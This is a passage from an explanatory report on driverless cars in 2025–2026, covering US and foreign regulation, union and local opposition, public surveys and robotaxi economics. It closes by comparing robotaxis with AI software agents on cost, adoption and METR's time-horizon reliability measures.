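The school-bus fix also shows that fast installation doesn't guarantee a good repair. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA was examining had happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had warned a year earlier that Waymo's fixes weren't working. It had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured it that the problem was fixed, The Robot Report noted. Waymo refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo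 agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

### The rules in late 2026

California has allowed robotaxi service to expand while tightening its supervision. On 14 August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) lists the counties. Since 1 July, police in the state have been able to issue a company a notice when its car appears to break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

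Philip Koopman told ABC7 News, in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that even a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company. He thinks a record of violations might motivate one, depending on what regulators do with it. The April rules give the DMV more ways to respond by letting it restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions. In November the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but left its city service running, whereas in 2023 it had suspended all of Cruise's driverless cars.

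NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, as Law360 reported in *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. That would help companies such as Tesla and Zoox, which build vehicles without pedals. The Trump administration is also working on rules for how driverless cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The federal government has mostly left such matters to the states. Congress has moved slowly. In 2017 the House passed a bill to raise the exemption limit to 100,000 vehicles a year, but it died in the Senate. A House draft in early 2026 proposed 90,000.

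In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan a month later. Virginia had no driverless cars in September, and Pope (2026), in *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet*, expected its legislature to consider a law in 2027.

Britain planned to allow small paid pilot services without safety drivers from spring 2026, before its full system of approvals takes effect. Germany's 2021 law on Level 4 cars requires separate approvals for the vehicle and the area where it will run. In August 2026 Waymo was only about to start mapping a German city and testing there with drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

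In China, local governments issue permits in stages, from tests with a safety driver to paid driverless rides. Wuhan and Chongqing gave Baidu permits for paid driverless rides in August 2022, two months after California approved Cruise's.

### Did permissive states get driverless cars sooner?

Arizona got Waymo's first public service, but the order after that doesn't favour the permissive states.

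| Place | State approval needed at launch | Waymo's driverless service for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs, Arizona | Company's own certification | October 2020 |
| San Francisco, California | DMV and CPUC | August 2023, with a waiting list |
| Los Angeles, California | DMV and CPUC | March 2024 |
| Austin, Texas | None | March 2025 |
| San Diego, California | DMV and CPUC | September 2026 |
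| Tampa, Florida | None | September 2026 |

Phoenix was also an easy place to begin, so its early start can't be credited to Arizona's rules alone. Texas is a better test of whether permits caused the delay. The state had gone more than seven years without requiring permits when Waymo opened in Austin, and by then the company was already serving two California cities. But Waymo is based in California and had other reasons to start there, so the comparison doesn't show that strict rules speed up deployment.

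The approval dates give a rough measure of one source of delay, review by the CPUC. It took eight months to review Waymo's first application, six weeks for the second, eight weeks for the third and six and a half months for the fourth. Cruise's first took seven months, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo waited more than two months after the DMV's latest approval before it applied to the CPUC. San Diego then opened at about the same time as Tampa and Denver, so the long review doesn't seem to have made it later than those cities. These figures leave out the DMV's reviews and any applications that companies decided not to make.

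Rules have a clearer effect on where companies operate. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved them to Arizona, where one of its cars killed Herzberg fifteen months later. Tesla chose Austin for its first robotaxis in 2025, when Texas still required no permit.

People who think regulation has led to deaths can point to Waymo's crash record, which implies about three fewer injury crashes for every million miles its cars replace. If an eight-month review held back 5 million miles of driving, it would have allowed about 15 extra injury crashes. The number would be far higher if the review also delayed all the growth that followed. But California let companies offer free rides under a separate pilot programme while they waited for permission to charge, and self-driving cars had not been shown to be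 safer than human drivers for most of the years when the forecasts were failing. The unanswered Origin application is a stronger example of harmful delay, though GM's later decision suggests that the project would have had money problems anyway. Carney (2026) also wants faster deployment, but argues in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* that the biggest obstacle is the lawyers who profit from crashes.

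The opposing view is that regulators protected the industry by removing a company the public had reason to distrust. Nobody can know what would have happened if Cruise had kept driving, but Waymo expanded quickly in California after the suspension. It also opened to the public in Arizona two and a half years after that state suspended Uber. Both cases suggest that the power to stop one company quickly matters more for public trust than a long review before launch. Regulators need accurate information to use that power well, and Cruise didn't provide it. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking, system failures and immobilised cars as well as collisions, so the DMV should have more evidence of its own if another company leaves something out.

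## Who opposes driverless cars, and how much do they slow them?

A better safety record won't win over everyone who opposes driverless cars. Many people who drive for a living oppose them because the cars may work well enough to take their jobs. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* (August 2025) argues that unions and anti-car campaigners increasingly want to stop the cars altogether, so stricter safety rules wouldn't satisfy them.

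### The opponents and their reasons

The Teamsters, a union that represents truck and delivery drivers, have led much of the opposition. *‘Attack on our way of life’* (Cristantiello, 2025) describes a Boston hearing where Michael Scarpa, a driver for the delivery company DHL, accepted that only cab and Uber drivers were under threat so far, but asked "when does it stop?" Alfred Potter, a ride-hail driver, told councillors about a 90-year-old hospital patient who needed a toilet halfway home. Potter found him one, and doubted that a robotaxi would have. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and Teamster, feared that a driverless car stuck in front of an ambulance could lead to someone's death.

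Taxi drivers have lost out to new technology before. In New York a medallion, the permit needed to run a yellow cab, sold for more than $1 million in 2014. Prices collapsed as Uber and Lyft grew, and many drivers still owed the money they had borrowed to buy their medallions.

City officials hear the complaints when a driverless car blocks a street, but they often have no power over the company. By early August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 55 cases that year of driverless cars getting in its way, and its chief said the cars weren't ready. Boston's streets chief said Waymo had not shown it could operate in a city like Boston, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). Officials there also raised concerns about congestion, emissions and access to the company's data. Cities that run buses and trains could also lose fares.

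Disabled people disagree about robotaxis because they have different needs. Greg Donnelly, who runs a centre for the blind near Boston, testified that human drivers "routinely" refuse blind passengers, whereas having a guide dog doesn't stop anyone from riding in a robotaxi. But someone who can't leave a wheelchair needs a ramp, and Waymo has met such requests by sending a van with a human driver. Road safety groups are divided too. The Massachusetts branch of Mothers Against Drunk Driving supports Waymo, while safety advocates in New York joined the unions against it.

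Some residents have acted against the cars directly. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The group wanted fewer cars of every kind and more public transport. People have also burned Waymo cars, but it is less clear whether they opposed driverless cars. A crowd burned one in San Francisco's Chinatown during Lunar New Year celebrations in February 2024, with no clear political aim, and people burned five more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. Waymo suspended some service after the Los Angeles fires but stayed in both cities.

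### San Francisco loses to the state

In California, the state regulates driverless cars, so San Francisco could only object when Waymo and Cruise asked to charge for driverless rides throughout the city. The city's resistance delayed the state commission's vote twice, by about six weeks in total, from 29 June to 10 August 2023. The commission then approved both companies by three votes to one. San Francisco sued in December, but Waymo kept operating.

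The city still controlled land use. In May 2023 its Board of Supervisors unanimously refused to let Waymo build a 44-space car park on a site the company owned. A retired Teamster had argued that Waymo might later use the site for automated deliveries, although the company said it was for staff parking. Understanding AI interprets the vote as a way to express frustration at the city's lack of authority over robotaxis. Robotaxis need depots, so local governments could hinder them more by refusing building permission than by protesting to the state.

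### Boston's human on board

In July 2025 Boston's councillors questioned Waymo for four hours, and the next day one of them, Erin Murphy, announced a proposal to require a human in every automated car. The ordinance's full title, given in the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*, mentions workers before emergency crews and residents.

The ordinance would bar driverless services until the city had studied their effects on traffic and employment. An advisory committee would then recommend whether to allow the cars at all. The Teamsters and the App Drivers Union, which represents ride-hail drivers, would both have seats on it (Reason 2025). Any company allowed to operate would still need a "human safety operator" in each car, able to intervene. Waymo, which spent years developing cars that need no driver, would therefore have to pay someone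 to sit in each one. Its representative called the proposal "an unprecedented ban".

The council put off a vote that October, and the unions have since won a bigger victory at state level. In spring 2026 the governor's office dropped a provision that would have legalised robotaxis across Massachusetts, after labour leaders met the state's economic development secretary. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) relays the *Boston Globe*'s report of this and describes the App Drivers Union as more than 70,000 strong. The unions kept campaigning, and *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) describes a rally they held in October. *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026) reports that a month later a former state transport secretary urged the state to set up oversight before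 the cars become common. Waymo's cars were on Boston's streets in August 2026, but with a human in the driver's seat.

Boston is a large ride-hail market. According to GBH, Massachusetts had 91 million ride-hail trips in 2024, and more than 40% of them started in Boston. That is about 700,000 rides a week, more than the "over half a million" Waymo was giving nationwide in November 2026.

### New York's withdrawn plan

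Governor Kathy Hochul's plan of January 2026 would have let cities such as Buffalo and Albany opt in to driverless pilot services and charged each company a $1 million fee. The plan excluded New York City, but Hochul still withdrew it in February, before legislators had formally considered it, citing opposition from "stakeholders, including in the legislature". Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*, attributes the withdrawal to an unusual alliance of unions, safety advocates and the Independent Drivers Guild, a drivers' group that Uber backs. Two Bronx legislators also introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

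Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of the year. Uber and a group it funds reported spending $13.8 million, mostly to support changes to car insurance law, and got most of what they wanted. Jefferson (2026) points out in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* that the results matched the spending. However, two cases aren't enough to show that the money decided the results, and the insurance changes didn't threaten drivers' jobs.

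No company may yet run a driverless service in New York State, and Waymo's permit to test in New York City with a human at the wheel has expired. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, blames the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions for keeping the company out of the city. In September a new Waymo-funded group, A Better Road Forward, began to campaign for driverless cars.

### Wuhan's taxi drivers

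Opposition in China has had less effect. In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan asked the city's transport authorities to limit Baidu's robotaxis, which numbered about 400 there. The company reported that four of its 159 cabs had stopped operating since April because of falling income. Baidu was charging 4 to 16 yuan for trips that cost 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary taxi. The petition set off a national argument about jobs on social media, but Baidu kept expanding the service.

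The drivers had good reason to complain about prices because Baidu was subsidising its fares. But its 400 cars can explain only a small part of any fall in income across a city with tens of thousands of taxi and ride-hail drivers. Ride-hailing had already brought in far more competitors.

### What the unions won and lost

| Place and year | What opponents wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 and 2024 | A human driver in self-driving vehicles over 10,000 pounds | Legislature passed both bills; the governor vetoed both |
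| Colorado, 2025 | A ban on large driverless trucks | Governor vetoed it |
| Washington State, 2025 | A human operator in every automated vehicle | Bill died in committee |
| Massachusetts, 2026 | No law to legalise robotaxis | Governor's office dropped the provision |
| New York State, 2026 | No robotaxi pilots | Governor withdrew the plan |
| California, 2026 | Keep the ban on heavy driverless trucks | State ended the ban in April; the Teamsters sued in August |
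| Minneapolis, 2026 | A paid human monitor in every car | Mayor vetoed it; the council failed to override him |
| Illinois, 2026 | No robotaxi pilot programme | Bill stalled as of November |

Opponents could usually block new laws that driverless cars needed, but they usually failed to get laws passed against the cars. Stopping a bill is easier than passing one, and a governor or mayor who likes the technology can veto a bill that passes. A union with equal strength in both states could therefore keep robotaxis out of New York but fail to remove them from California.

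Minneapolis came close to requiring driverless cars to have monitors, who would have earned at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Supporters cited both safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The council passed the rule but failed to overturn a veto on 15 October (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026). Portland, Oregon, hasn't decided. In July its councillors were discussing limits on fleet size and whether to allow the cars at all (Pickar, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*, 2026).

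Opponents' longest-lasting success was against driverless trucks. California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles, partly because of union objections, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. The ban probably didn't delay the industry much, because the company Aurora only began hauling freight without a driver in Texas in spring 2025, a year before California changed its rules. The Teamsters warn that the new rules could eventually put around 400,000 people out of work, according to Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. Driverless trucks would have to become common and cheap before that could happen.

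### What do people say in surveys?

Most Americans are wary of driverless cars. Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 adults in November 2021 and found that 44% thought their widespread use would be a bad idea for society, while 26% thought it a good idea. The rest were mostly unsure. In the same survey, 63% said they would not want to ride in one, up from 56% in 2017. The market research company J.D. Power scores how ready consumers are for automated vehicles, and its score fell to 37 out of 100 in 2023, the second fall in two years.

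The motoring organisation AAA has asked about fear for longer, in surveys of roughly a thousand American adults or drivers.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car | What had happened since the survey above |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg |
| Early 2022 | 55% | Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix |
| Early 2023 | 68% | Publicity about crashes of cars with driver assistance |
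| Early 2024 | 66% | A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian |
| Early 2025 | 61% | Waymo expanded in California |

Fear of driverless cars was falling by 2025, but only 13% of drivers said they would trust one, up from 9% the year before. The rest were afraid or unsure.

Slotkin notes that people who have ridden in driverless cars are much more confident in them than people who haven't. Part of that gap must exist because people who are frightened of the cars are unlikely to order one. Polling the same city over time avoids some of this problem. GrowSF, a San Francisco political group that favours robotaxis, found that 44% of the city's voters supported them in 2023 and 67% in July 2025. The group favoured robotaxis in both years, so its bias is unlikely to explain the rise. Voters saw the cars every day between the two polls, so familiarity probably explains some of it. Cruise had also left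 the streets by the second poll, which may have helped Waymo.

### Why does one failure outweigh a crash rate?

In October 2025 a Waymo killed a cat called KitKat outside a San Francisco shop. The death made national news, and a city supervisor proposed letting each county's voters decide whether to allow robotaxis. Crashes involving human drivers kill about 115 Americans on an average day, and few of those deaths get national coverage.

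Slotkin offers several explanations. Nearly all drivers think they are better than average, so they compare the machine with an idealised version of themselves. People can forgive a driver who made a mistake and is sorry, but a software error looks like a company's bad decision. People also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after the same mistake, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion.

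Experiments support the last of these. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model forecast and make errors chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the person.

AAA's figures only partly support the idea that vivid failures drive public opinion. Fear rose ten points within weeks of Herzberg's death, too much to be chance with samples of that size. But it didn't rise after the Cruise crash, which was in the news for months. The biggest rise in the table came before the Cruise crash, and AAA attributed it to crashes in which drivers had relied too much on driver assistance. Many people may not distinguish those cars from driverless ones, so Waymo may have suffered for other companies' failures.

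Giving extra weight to one failure can also be reasonable, since a whole fleet shares the same software. A low injury rate does not address the concerns of a fire chief whose engine is stuck behind a stopped robotaxi, or of a driver who expects to lose work. Slotkin himself accepts that the fear of losing jobs is not a misperception that safety data could correct.

### Which launches did opposition stop?

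Opposition can't explain why the early forecasts failed, because driverless car companies faced few organised opponents in the mid-2010s. Matthew Wansley, then the top lawyer at the start-up NuTonomy, told Understanding AI that testing in Boston had gone well and that the city and state had tried to understand the technology. NuTonomy's fleet was too small to attract much attention, which fits the later pattern of resistance growing as the cars came closer to carrying paying passengers.

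Since 2023, the delay caused by opposition has varied by place. San Francisco's objections delayed Waymo by weeks. In San Diego, the transit agency's protest caused a delay of at most six and a half months, the length of the state's review, and probably much less.

New York, Massachusetts and Illinois have no driverless service. Together they have about 40 million people, more than a tenth of the American population. In Chicago, Waymo was still mapping the streets in November while the state's autonomous vehicle bill stalled over drivers' fears for their jobs, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). It is hard to tell how long opponents have delayed driverless services in any of these states, because Waymo might not have been ready to launch there. All three have snowy winters, and Waymo has little experience of snow. In New York, Hochul's plan would not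 have opened New York City to driverless services.

So far, opposition has probably changed where robotaxis run more than how many there are. Waymo had about 4,500 cars in November, and it can use cars in Tampa that it can't use in Boston. Bans will start to reduce the total number of rides once the company has more cars than it can use in the places that allow them.

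## What does it take to add one more car, or one more software agent?

Waymo plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). To do that, it has to buy, equip, park and charge about 16,000 more cars. A company that wants five times as many software agents at work mostly needs more computing time, which it can rent.

### Opening a city and filling it with cars

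Much of the work of starting service in a city comes before the first paying ride. Besides mapping, testing and permits, the company needs depots where staff can charge, clean and repair the cars, and a crew to fetch cars that get stuck. Local police and firefighters have to learn how to stop and move a driverless car. If a car uses 0.3 kilowatt-hours a mile, charging 100 cars that each drive 190 miles a day takes about 5,700 kilowatt-hours daily, roughly as much as 200 American homes use.

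Adding a hundred more cars takes no new map, but it does take a hundred vehicles, each with a parking space and a share of a charger. Waymo's newest vehicle is the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds in Ningbo. Waymo and its supplier Magna fit the sensors and computers in Mesa, Arizona.

This takes time. By August 2026 Waymo had imported more than 3,200 of the vans, but only "more than 100" were in service, according to Carscoops. Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* reported nearly 1,000 at the Mesa factory, with hundreds ready to deploy. To reach 20,000 cars on schedule, Waymo would have to add about 1,100 a month, three times as many as it was importing each month earlier in the year. It had also aimed for a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but it was providing little more than half a million in mid-November and will almost certainly miss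 that target.

### What a robotaxi costs

Waymo doesn't publish the price of an Ojai, and outside estimates run from about $74,000 to $125,000. The highest estimate comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, and Sherwood News breaks it down into $38,000 for the van and about $85,000 for the self-driving equipment. The lowest estimate, in *The First Mass-Produced Robotaxi Is Here*, leaves out tariffs and includes a sensor price the author calls "basically made up".

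Sources also disagree about the tariff. Carscoops, citing *Forbes*, puts it at 127.5%, which raises the price of a $38,000 van to about $86,500 before Waymo adds any equipment. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Imports 3,200 Zeekr Robotaxis Despite Super High Tariffs* (2026) puts the tariff at 102.5% and the resulting price at $78,000. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* reports that the tariff applies only to a stripped-down body worth $10,000 to $20,000, but the *Forbes* figure is more credible because it comes from import declarations. Waymo has said its driving hardware now costs less than $20,000 per vehicle. These figures suggest an Ojai costs a little over $100,000, about half as much as the Jaguars it is replacing.

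Tesla's cars are cheaper because they rely on cameras. A Model Y robotaxi costs about $45,000, and Tesla's target for the Cybercab is under $30,000. Baidu's robotaxi already costs $28,000 to $30,000, according to Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi*. Every Cybercab built in Texas so far has gone into Tesla's own fleet, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026). Tesla hopes to deliver some to customers by the end of the year but doesn't expect to let customers' cars drive unsupervised until mid-2027.

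### When does a robotaxi undercut a human driver?

The blog Live in the Future estimates that one Ojai car costs $45,692 a year to run. It assumes $25,000 for depreciation (a $100,000 vehicle that lasts four years), $8,000 for insurance, $5,000 for cleaning and operations, $4,000 for maintenance, $1,867 for remote staff and $1,825 for charging. At 120 miles a day, or 43,800 miles a year, the total comes to $1.04 a mile.

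Passengers don't pay for empty miles, though, so if 47.9% of the miles are empty, as in California last summer, each mile with a passenger has to bring in $2.00.

For comparison, suppose a human driver wants $20 an hour, covers 20 miles in that time and spends 40 cents a mile on the car. Each mile then costs $1.40. If the driver covers 40% of those miles without a passenger, each passenger mile costs $2.33.

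The table applies the same method to four cars. The last column assumes that charging, cleaning and maintenance costs grow with distance and that the other costs are fixed. The blog includes no remote staff costs for Tesla, which is unrealistic, so the table uses Waymo's. It also uses Waymo's share of empty miles for every car, and the Model Y's other running costs for the Cybercab.

| Car | Assumed price | Cost per mile | Cost per passenger mile | Miles a day needed to undercut the human driver |
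|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar | $175,000 | $1.49 | $2.87 | 155 |
| Waymo's Ojai | $100,000 | $1.04 | $2.00 | 99 |
| Tesla's Model Y | $45,000 | $0.66 | $1.27 | 56 |
| Tesla's Cybercab, at its target price | $30,000 | $0.58 | $1.10 | 46 |

Waymo's 4,488 cars were driving about 6 million miles a week in late November, or roughly 190 miles per car per day. On these assumptions, both of its vehicle models already cost less to run than a human driver.

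However, the blog's list leaves out depot rent, chargers and interest. Dina (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* that Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate. That margin alone adds $5,250 a year to the cost of a $100,000 car. If the missing items came to $10,000 a year, an Ojai would have to drive 127 miles a day to break even, and a Jaguar 184. The Jaguar would then barely cover its costs, which helps explain why Waymo is willing to pay such a high tariff to replace it.

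The comparison depends most on the assumptions about empty miles and drivers' wages. If Waymo cut its empty miles to 30%, an Ojai's cost per passenger mile would fall from $2.00 to $1.49. If drivers earned $5 an hour instead of $20, a human-driven mile would cost $1.08, and even a Cybercab at its target price would not undercut it. Robotaxis therefore have the clearest advantage where wages are high. The consultancy BCG (2026) says costs could fall to as little as 80 cents a kilometre in the United States, or $1.29 a mile, and half that in China.

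Remote staff add little to Waymo's costs because each worker covers so many cars. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress. At around $9 an hour, the wage implied by the blog's figure, that ratio would cost about $27,000 per car each year, more than the Ojai's depreciation.

Lower costs haven't yet meant lower fares. The price-comparison company Obi simulated about 94,000 ride requests in the San Francisco Bay Area between November 2025 and January 2026. SoftwareSeni reports average fares of $19.69 for Waymo, $17.47 for Uber, $15.47 for Lyft and $8.17 for Tesla. Tesla still had people at the wheel there, so savings on drivers' pay don't explain its lower fares.

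Waymo as a whole is also far from profitable. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). If Waymo accounted for most of that loss, it lost roughly $30 for every driverless mile. Very little of that can be the cost of running the cars, so most of it must go on engineering and expansion. When Karpathy told Patel that Waymo's cars are "not economical", he was counting the whole enterprise's spending as well as the cost of each car. He is still right about the enterprise, though an extra Ojai probably pays for itself.

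### What another agent costs

Patel suggested to Karpathy that the comparison with software agents fails on this point. Starting another session of an AI model costs much less than building another car, and the developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Karpathy agreed. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he said, and he expected industries to adapt much faster as a result.

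Suppose a software agent attempts a task that would take a skilled person three hours. It reads 2 million tokens (pieces of words) at $3 per million and writes 50,000 at $15 per million, so the computing costs $6.75. A person who earns $60 an hour would cost $180.

Someone also has to check the agent's work. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and each attempt takes ten minutes to check, a successful result costs about $21, with more of that going to checking than to computing. The agent stays cheaper than the person as long as checking takes less than about two and a quarter hours. These prices are invented, and an agent that fails once may fail again in the same way. But for many office tasks, whether an agent is worth using is unlikely to depend on the cost of computing.

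Published costs for large agent projects call for caution. Google said its agents built an operating system for $916. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned that figure in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and argued for independent evaluation.

A developer can release a better agent to every customer in a day, and customers need no new equipment. Waymo can also update its robotaxis quickly, and in June it installed new software in its whole fleet within two weeks. Robotaxi software is as easy to copy as any other software, but each copy needs its own car.

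Software agents need physical equipment too. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and Hong notes that most of it went on technical infrastructure such as servers, networking equipment and data centres. The same money would buy more than 400,000 Ojais at Morgan Stanley's price. Adding another agent is cheap only when there is a spare server to run it. But one server can work for a bank in the morning and a hospital in another city in the afternoon, whereas a robotaxi can only pick up passengers near it.

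### Why release is not the same as use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that being able to copy software cheaply doesn't make people adopt it quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that "adoption is about software use, not availability". Even if everyone gets a free product on the same day, people still have to change their habits and learn what can go wrong, and organisations may have to change how they divide up work.

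Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners who switched to electric power saw large gains only when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

They also question the evidence that people have taken up AI unusually fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But computers were expensive, and most people used AI so rarely that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

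Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* on 10 November, when they announced a new research organisation. They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also criticise people who identify a bottleneck without asking how to ease it. If clinical trials limit how fast AI can produce new medicines, for example, people should ask how to make trials faster. They cite resistance to self-driving cars as an example of protecting the status quo over progress.

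The estimate of working hours is more than two years old, and people use AI much more now. The number of firms with an agent would be a poor replacement, because a firm where two people tried one counts the same as a firm where agents do half the work. Firms rarely publish how much of their work agents do. Revenue is a better clue, since many business customers pay for each token they use. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $100 billion a year would be unlikely if most customers had barely started.

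Programmers adopted AI especially fast. By the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were using AI to help write about a third of new software functions, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. That was two and a half years after GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant of this kind. Robotaxis have taken far longer to account for one in every ten thousand miles driven in the United States. But this comparison makes the coding AI look better than it should, because programmers were still supervising it.

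### Much more code, slightly more software

The best test of both arguments is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of what programmers produced with AI tools. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The researchers also ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI, to check whether developers simply adopt new tools when they are about to get busy.

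Each generation of coding tools further increased the number of commits, or saved sets of changes. Software that completes lines of code raised it by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But the gains shrank at each step towards a finished product.

| Measure of output | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
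|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still review changes and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, finished software *Y* depends on code *C* and human effort *H*:

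*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises *Y* by only 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by at most 26%. Doubling both code and human effort would double *Y*.

The researchers then looked at whether anyone used the extra software. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, with a sharp increase in Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't show which.

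These results support Narayanan and Kapoor, with some limits. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, where an agent's work could be valuable without appearing in an app store. A count of releases also doesn't measure improvements in the releases themselves. And a 30% rise in releases within four years of Copilot's launch is much faster than anything in the history of factory electrification.

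Karpathy and Patel are right that supplying another agent is far easier than supplying another car. In programming, the scarce resource is now the time of the people who check and release the work. Demirer and colleagues expect future gains to depend partly on whether AI can write code that needs less review or take over the later stages itself.

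## How reliable are software agents, and how fast are they improving?

Software agents can finish much longer tasks than they could a year ago, but the best-known figures describe tasks that they complete only half the time. Those figures are useful for measuring how fast agents are improving, but they are little help in deciding whether people can stop checking the agents' work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

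METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually finishes much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the work, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%:

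chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original software tasks β averaged about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 (e^0.6). An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about 35% of two-hour tasks.

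The people whose times METR uses to measure task length start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knew the project would often be quicker. Unlike most office work, the tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

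### Software compared with Tesla

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the measure to other fields, mostly by reusing published test scores. Horizons for programming, mathematics contests and science questions were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubling every two to six months. Agents that operate a computer through its screen or a web browser had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but these were growing about as fast. In one of those tests, three-quarters of the failures the testers examined involved clicking in the wrong place.

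The horizon of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) grew far more slowly than those in the software group, at about 0.6 doublings a year, or about 50% annually. Even at the slowest rate in the software group, horizons quadruple in a year.

METR had no set of scored driving tasks for Teslas, so it used Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two apps to estimate how far owners drive between disengagements, when the human takes over. METR left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway driving equal weight, and converted miles to time at 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

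If disengagements happen at a constant rate, the formula Kalra and Paddock used applies, and the chance of avoiding one falls to 50% after about 0.69 (ln 2) times the average gap between them. A car that needs a human every 100 minutes on average therefore has a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes.

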